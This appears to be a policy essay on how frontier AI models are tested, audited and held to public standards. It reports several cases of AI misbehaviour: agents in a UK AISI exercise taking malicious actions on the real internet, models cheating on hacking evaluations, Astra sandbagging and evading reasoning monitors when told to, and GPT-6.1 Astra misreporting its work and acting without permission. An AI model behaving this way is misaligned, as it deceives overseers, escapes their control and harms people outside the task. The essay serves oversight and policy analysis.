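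Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

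These conditions were easier than those of a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching the network, and some Windows protections were disabled for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations, therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended company. It still told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

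That advice is the early warning that supporters of government visibility want. However, it came two weeks after the public release of GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the institute had tested a pre-release version. Officials may have warned important organisations privately before then, but everyone else had to prepare for a model already in use.

### What a test can miss

Evaluators often have too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed on five business days with Astra and received four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before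 a release.

More computers do not fully solve this, because evaluators can start a hundred runs at once but must read the results to learn that a test is faulty. If one round takes 42.6 hours, as the median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy did, six calendar days allow at most three rounds, before counting any time for analysis.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model breaks its limits in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent:

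chance of seeing no violation = (1 − p)^(number of runs)

If a model breaks its limits in 1% of runs, testers have an 89% chance of seeing no violations in 12 runs and a 5% chance in 300. At $168 a run, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which is little for a government. Tests of this size would almost certainly miss a violation rate of one in 100,000, which could still cause a great deal of trouble if the model performs millions of tasks a day.

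The tested version may also differ from the one customers use. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. A test without safeguards shows what a thief could do with the weights, or what a user could do after a jailbreak. To estimate the danger from ordinary customers, evaluators also need to test the model with its safeguards on, and repeat the test when the developer changes them.

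Failing a test doesn't establish an upper limit on a model's ability. Before Astra's release, the private evaluator Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets" (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Astra later defeated Zero Energy, a test target that lacked some real-world defences, in every completed run. The results do not strictly conflict, because the targets differed, but a company or regulator that had treated the first result as an upper limit would have been too confident. UK AISI treats its own results as the minimum that models can do.

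A harder problem than any of these is that models may recognise a test and behave well only while they are being tested. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its supply-chain result. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection. The experiment shows that the monitoring would not reliably have caught Astra hiding its abilities, but not that Astra does so by choice, since it was following instructions.

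Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results from one setting provide little information about others. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Tests can therefore support some conclusions about a model's behaviour, but a clean result from one simulation is weak evidence that the model is safe in every setting.

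Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise that required agents to get through three connected simulated environments. It gave them live internet access to download tools and switched off the models' cyber classifiers, OpenAI later said. On 28 July, staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. According to CyberScoop, the agents had taken 19 malicious actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs, such as trying to insert harmful code into an open-source project and using fake identities to contact real people. OpenAI says two of the 19 actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's model.

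The institute had also found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). It has since tightened the security of its evaluations and published an account of the changes on 1 October (AISI). It also ran the later Zero Energy tests without internet access. A government that wants to test dangerous models therefore needs containment at least as good as the developers'.

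### What an auditor would inspect

Most of these problems concern the model. An auditor looks at the company's records and staff, and would probably want to examine:

- the results of all dangerous-capability tests, including unpublished ones, to see whether the published results are typical;
- logs of who copied or changed the weights, and whether the security matches the company's safety framework;
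- a sample of alerts from the systems that monitor AI agents, to see whether anyone investigated them;
- records of release decisions, to see whether the people named in the framework made them and had the required evidence.

Interviews with staff would help the auditor interpret these records.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

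The lowest level, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues regard it as a baseline for frontier developers. AAL-2 requires more access and a broader review of the organisation, which they propose as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The highest levels move towards continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. AAL-4 would suit the most demanding uses, such as an agreement between rival states, but it depends on methods that do not yet exist.

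METR's review of automated research at Anthropic is probably closest to the lower levels, because the team worked for a fixed period and depended on the company for its evidence. Such an audit can catch exaggeration and carelessness, but is much less likely to catch a company that keeps a second set of records.

### Audit laws and proposals

California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any or to undergo audits. The EU Code of Practice calls for signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched and cannot find one.

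Illinois's annual audits do not begin until 2028, so a model released in early 2027 could be in use for a year before the first one. Even after they begin, a developer may release several models between audits. An annual audit is better suited to checking whether a company follows its procedures than whether a particular model is safe.

Two California bills address who may audit AI systems. One of them, AB 1405, as the State Assembly passed it in 2025, would require auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out any AI audit mandated by state law. Members of the public could also report an auditor's misconduct. Registration would make auditors identifiable, but it wouldn't show that they are competent.

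SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. This would have given companies a reason to seek certification without a mandate, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The scheme would therefore have depended on the Attorney General's willingness to withdraw a body's designation.

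Demand for auditors may grow faster than supply. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted laws of this kind, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The six companies that signed the White House accord committed to four layers of checks, Mascellino reported. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) during training and deployment. An internal team checks these controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process.

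On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force fixed the first dates, according to CNA (2026):

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls; aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

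The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works. It could also advise on the standards, but it would later be judging rules it had helped write.

The accord's wording limits what an audit can establish. The auditor is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but the company decides what is intended. If it intends to review one in a thousand alerts and does so reliably, its controls pass. To judge whether that is enough, the auditor needs a standard from outside the company, and so far the signatories have promised only to hold meetings and develop standards.

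Anthropic has gone beyond periodic audits. In mid-September, it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR called this the first arrangement of its kind in the field, and Altman has expressed interest in a similar one for OpenAI. An annual auditor arrives after decisions are made, but embedded evaluators could watch a training run and ask questions beforehand. They could also grow close to the people they are checking. Banking supervisors have had the same problem with examiners who work inside large banks, and have sometimes rotated staff in response.

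### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company selects its own auditor. NPR reported that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, and that the announcements did not address the possible conflict of interest. US securities rules would prohibit a comparable arrangement in financial auditing, because they bar an auditor from having a direct or material indirect business relationship with its client. The relationship gives outsiders a reason to doubt a favourable report, though it does not show that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient.

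Non-profit evaluators have milder versions of the problem. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that some overlap is probably unavoidable, because people with the right expertise are likely to have crossed paths during their careers.

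Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required environmental audits. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

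The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the quality of a safety review. Even so, a state could copy most of the design by charging developers a fee, assigning auditors at random from an approved list and having a second team repeat part of each audit. Random assignment would work poorly while few organisations have the expertise, and developers would object to showing their most valuable secrets to an auditor they did not choose. A regulator could instead let each developer choose from the list and require a change of auditor every few years.

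Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. The four days SecureBio was given are evidence for his view. An evaluator with a legal right to 20 days would not have to choose between a rushed assessment and no assessment.

### Whistleblowers

Auditors mostly see what the company shows them, so employees are an important second source of information. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous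 reports, send each person who reports a concern a monthly update on their response, and brief their directors on these reports at least every quarter.

The definition leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer who maintains the computing cluster. California's general whistleblower law covers her if she reasonably believes the company is breaking the law, but it may not protect her if she reports a danger that involves no breach of law. New York relies on its general labour law, which protects current and former employees and many contractors who report a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

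The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. But most frontier developers do their research in the United States, where an employee who contacts the AI Office could find European protection hard to enforce. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would fill part of this gap by protecting people who report AI security flaws or violations to federal authorities.

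### Penalties for false or missing reports

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or not following its own safety framework. The same maximum applies to unreported incidents. The law excuses a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has some reason to promise less in it. New York sets a higher limit for repeated violations, so a company that repeatedly fails to report can be fined more there.

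The EU can impose much larger fines, including for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request or refusing to give evaluators access to a model. The limit is 3% of annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A US developer faces no fine for staying out of the June 2026 framework or missing a date in the accord. But it is a federal crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to an agency, even in a voluntary submission, and the individuals responsible can face up to five years in prison. That law would generally not cover a lie to a private auditor hired under the accord, because the auditor reports to the company's board and not to the government.

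## Public standards for training, release and withdrawal decisions

A developer can report every test result truthfully and still release a model it should have held back, because honest reporting does not settle how much danger is too much. A standard has to settle that, and a usable one specifies six things:

- the harm to prevent;
- the level of capability or risk at which the standard applies;
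- the evidence that shows whether a model has reached that level;
- the safeguards a developer then needs;
- who judges whether those safeguards are good enough;
- what happens if they are not.

If any of these is missing, the developer decides it. For example, if a law banned "unsafe" releases without saying what counts as evidence, each company could choose tests that its own model passes.

Most existing standards for frontier models are company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one, the first in September 2023. Two of the best known are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 require developers to have such a policy but let them decide much of what it says. China has a national standard for generative AI services,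 GB/T 45654-2025, which is mostly about what a model writes.

| Part of the standard | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy | EU Code | California's SB 53 | China's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Catastrophes, for instance from biological weapons or runaway AI research | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and other risks the developer identifies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Illegal or harmful content, discrimination, violations of people's rights |
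| Level | "High" and "Critical" capability in three fields | Capability thresholds set by the company | Tiers that the developer sets and justifies | Thresholds that the developer sets | Numerical pass marks |
| Evidence | Automated tests and expert studies | Capability tests and periodic risk reports | Model tests, with outside evaluators for the riskiest models | The developer's own assessments | Samples of training data and answers |
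| Safeguards | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Security and misuse protections that grow with capability | Enough to make the risk acceptable, with a safety margin | The developer's choice | Filters, refusals and monitoring |
| Judge | The chief executive; the board of directors can reverse the decision | Company leaders | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The developer | The provider or a hired assessor, then the internet regulator |
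| Consequence | No release; at the Critical level, no further development until safeguards are specified | Since February 2026, no general promise to pause | Stop, restrict, withdraw or recall | A fine for breaking the published policy | No approval to offer the service to the public |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. A model with High cyber capability can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A model with Critical cyber capability can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before releasing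 a High model and while developing a Critical one.

Staff run automated tests and write up the results for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper study. Another report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains. The group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can decide without the group.

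The framework describes dangerous capabilities in some detail but is vague about how good the safeguards have to be. Its appendix suggests evidence, such as how often a monitor catches a harmful action, but doesn't require any score. One capability threshold does contain a number. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times at Anthropic in October 2026, which would fall well short of that, although METR used a different measure and baseline.

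OpenAI may also relax its requirements in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its requirements secretly, but its minimum standard still depends on what its least careful rival does.

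Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A rewritten policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped this promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It relies on published safety roadmaps and on risk reports like the one METR reviewed.

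The serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will lead the field. But the change makes the consequence of a dangerous test result depend on the state of the market, which the company assesses for itself. A weaker promise does not necessarily lead to weaker conduct. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. However, the public lost the ability to predict when Anthropic would stop.

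### Standards in law

The EU Code lets each developer that signs it decide what level of risk is acceptable, but constrains how the developer decides. For each systemic risk, the developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain how it uses them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests are wrong or safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and then assess the risk again.

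Two companies can therefore set different limits for the same danger and both comply. But the AI Office receives both companies' reasoning and can ask the one with the looser limit to explain the difference. Over time, this could produce a common limit without anyone having to guess the right number at the start.

California has no equivalent of this comparison. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its thresholds and safeguards, follow them, review them every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. These promises are enforceable while they last, but a developer may drop a promise to pause if it publishes the change and its reasons.

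The document that contains the promise also matters. OpenAI wrote a separate policy for the Californian and European rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which adopts their legal definitions of harm. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would count as a catastrophe under that policy but fall far below the threshold for "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. (OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.) A commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the one to halt development, may be harder for California to enforce.

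China's standard is the only one of the five with pass marks. A national standards committee set them out in TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that the national standard builds on. TC260-003 requires a provider to draw at least 4,000 items at random from its training data, and human reviewers must find at least 96% of them acceptable. The provider then puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer.

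These pass marks make the result hard to dispute, and the limit on refusals stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. But a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers are insults, but a single accurate answer about biological weapons could matter more than the other 999. A pass rate counts every failure equally, so it suits frequent, minor harms better than rare catastrophes.

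### Putting a number on acceptable risk

A risk threshold takes severity into account. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses a benchmark of no more than one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. For a country with about 100 reactors, this means one such accident a century on average. To compare dangers of different sizes, analysts multiply the probability of each by the harm it would do. For a model that might help people make biological weapons, the calculation could be:

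added deaths per year = attempts per year × added chance of success per attempt × deaths per successful attack

Suppose that 10 groups a year try to make such a weapon, that a model without safeguards raises each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that block 90% of the help reduce this to 10. If the regulator's limit is 20 expected deaths a year, the company may release the model only with the safeguards.

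The figures are invented, and better ones are hard to find. If the number of groups and the added chance of success could each be ten times higher or lower, the estimate with safeguards ranges from 0.1 to 1,000 deaths a year. A company that wanted to release the model and a critic of the release could defend assumptions at opposite ends of that range.

Reactor engineers estimate the chance of a major accident by combining records of how often parts such as pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Unlike a valve, an AI safeguard faces attackers who adapt to it. Safeguards can also fail together, since one jailbreak may get past both a model's training and the filter behind it. Models change every few months, faster than anyone can collect data on them. Even specialists can misjudge the near future. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would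 defeat its Zero Energy network, but two did.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung concluded in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies should define risk thresholds and use them to work out capability thresholds, but base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. Their example of a risk threshold is a limit on how far a model may raise the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They thought regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

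The evidence has improved since 2024, but mostly for minor misbehaviour. UK AISI's agents took malicious actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, which is enough to roughly estimate the rate under those conditions. It isn't enough to estimate the probability that an agent will shut down a hospital network. For now, a regulator could ask a company for a range of probabilities and the assumptions behind it, and be suspicious of a single precise figure.

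### Safety cases and OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

A safety case can use such estimates without depending on them entirely. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For instance, a developer might claim that a model cannot cause serious cyber harm during training because it has no route to the internet, monitors would stop it if it found one, and it rarely tries. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. Anthropic researchers who have published sketches of safety cases write that the ideal conclusion would be an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

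Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as a way to justify deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identified three obstacles to their use: the method was immature, nobody knew how to assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and developers and regulators lacked the capacity to review the cases.

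OpenAI now wants to apply the method before deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of those in aviation. According to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*, Altman had said earlier that month that companies wrote their older policies when they worried mainly about releasing a finished model. The attack on Hugging Face by models under evaluation had shown that waiting until release was too late.

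The Chinese article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how the process works:

1. The team responsible for the run argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are good enough.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
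4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a newly found security flaw, the company must have a plan ready to pause every affected run.

Auditors get enough access to verify the claims, and OpenAI publishes its findings after it has investigated a serious incident.

These guidelines are much stronger than the Preparedness Framework on who judges the risk and what follows from that judgment, because a veto held by three people is harder to override than advice given to one. However, all three work for OpenAI, and the chief executive could presumably replace them. The guidelines also let the three decide what level of risk would justify a veto.

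The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They also don't cover pre-training, the stage that Anthropic chose to delay. On 18 November, OpenAI partly closed these gaps with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

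In August, OpenAI began requiring its teams to pause suspicious activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computation used to run the models it covers. Few companies would accept that expense indefinitely if their rivals did not.

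### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. For that level, the Preparedness Framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The April 2025 version specified no such safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

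OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. By then it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In its 1 September announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI both rated the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

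On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra as soon as it suspected Astra was at the Critical level, since the framework also calls for extreme caution with models forecast to reach that level. OpenAI could reply that the instruction to halt applies only to a confirmed rating, and that the safeguards were ready by the time it confirmed one. The text allows both readings, and only OpenAI was entitled to choose between them.

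There was strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit software flaws. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

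It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a separate filter caught 95% of the requests Astra did not refuse, about four in every thousand requests would still get through. The framework sets no maximum for this rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would be acceptable.

The monitors that OpenAI uses to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works had become a weaker safeguard. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. To its credit, OpenAI published this finding, but it also judged for itself that the remaining safeguards made up for the weaker monitoring.

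OpenAI therefore wrote the standard, applied it and made the release decision. Its staff and leaders saw the most evidence. UK AISI and private evaluators tested the model, and US officials reviewed it under the voluntary federal framework, but none of them could block the release. The public got the system card. OpenAI restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

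A public standard would have had to describe the safeguards for a Critical model before such a model existed, so OpenAI would not have been writing the requirements while it had a product that needed to meet them. The standard could also have required OpenAI to address outside findings, such as UK AISI's on supply-chain attacks, in its release decision. OpenAI might still have chosen a restricted release with heavy monitoring, which is a reasonable way to give defenders a head start, but outsiders could have compared that decision with a fixed requirement.

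### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had become worse in two ways. She said it was more deceptive about what it had and had not done for the user. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

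This decision is difficult to trace to a published rule. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern a model's capabilities, whereas 6.1 failed because of how it tended to behave. The framework does list "instruction alignment" among the claims a company can use to show that a powerful model is safe, so a worse result would have weakened the case for release. But it sets no minimum result for instruction alignment. OpenAI later wrote that it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

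The two explanations would matter differently under a standard, because a company that dropped a disappointing product would be free to change its mind when a competitor pulled ahead, while a company that failed a safety requirement would not. The decisions look the same from outside. Jain's account gives the direction of the change but no scores, and the evidence remained with OpenAI's staff.

Jain also compared the model with its predecessor. That is sensible for a company that wants steady improvement, but it would make a poor public standard, because a developer whose last model was very deceptive could pass with one that was slightly less so. A public standard would need a fixed limit on deception and unauthorised action. Revising tests is good practice, but the standard would also need a fixed version of each test, because scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.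 OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, six days before news of the cancellation, and added Astra's results on the new versions to its system card.

Such a limit would also have required a competitor with the same results to hold its model back. The standard could also have covered whether OpenAI's staff could keep using 6.1 internally and the conditions for releasing a repaired version. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

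### The case for common rules

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the competitive argument on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

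Competition can weaken companies' voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because others might not stop. If every developer had to meet the same requirement, neither company would need to make its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Outsiders could also compare companies directly instead of reading twelve policies with different definitions.

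The proposal has two large gaps. It leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom. And it depends on a measure that may not work. Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to one in six lowers the perplexity to 6, so a lower number means better prediction. Developers can track perplexity throughout pre-training, so a limit could apply before a model is finished.

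But a model's perplexity depends on the text a company uses for the test and on how the model divides text into tokens. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress in an essay of 22 November. He acknowledges that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so others cannot verify them. Perplexity also has the weakness that compute thresholds showed with GPT-5, because much of a model's ability now comes from later training. An outside body could make the values comparable by running every model on the same secret text, but they would still not capture gains from reasoning.

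The requirement OpenAI proposes for the first threshold is more promising. Developers would have to show that they can still monitor their models. OpenAI's own flagship had just become harder to monitor, so the company might have difficulty meeting this requirement with future models. That is some evidence against the suspicion that it only wants rules it already meets.

### Rules fixed too early

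In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He recommended that companies treat safety policies as they treat products, adopting rough versions early and improving them as they learn. GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates his concern, because a law that had copied the capability thresholds of 2025 would not have addressed a model whose main fault was deception.

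Karnofsky also proposed that critics focus less on a policy's lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions. OpenAI does not do well by this measure. It left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified in April 2025 and still had not specified them almost 16 months later, when it suspected it had such a model. Releasing a policy early and revising it later works only if somebody makes sure the company revises it.

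Common rules could also favour the companies already ahead. According to Zvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They have the relevant expertise, but they could write their own methods into the rules. For instance, a requirement to monitor a model's written reasoning would exclude a newcomer whose model does not reason in readable text, even if that model were safer in other ways. Altman and Brockman accept that standards must allow for different technical approaches. A standard can do this by specifying a required result, such as the share of sabotage attempts a developer must detect, and letting developers choose the method. Revenue thresholds like California's would also exempt newcomers with little revenue from the heavier duties.

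The third danger is box-ticking, in which a company produces the documents without making its systems safe. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* recommends scoring the quality of a document separately from confidence in its evidence, because a well-organised report can rest on data that no outsider can see. OpenAI's dissent report would be a partial remedy if an outsider wrote it, because a colleague who has to keep working with the training team may not look hard for flaws.

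The best reply to all three objections is to set the process in law and leave the numbers open to revision. A legislature would define the harm, say who judges it and set the consequences. A technical body would choose the tests, scores and safeguards, publish them in dated versions and review them every six months or after a serious incident. The old version would stay in force until a new one replaced it, so a delay could not leave a gap like OpenAI's in August. The body would have to publish its reasons for relaxing any standard.

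The EU Code already works partly in this way, but without common numbers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced that OpenAI supports mandatory national rules based on capability. The company argues in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Evidence may be the best place to start, because companies that disagree about acceptable risk can still agree on how to run a test. The six competitors that signed the White House accord have promised minimum internal standards by 31 January, which will show whether they can agree at least on evidence.

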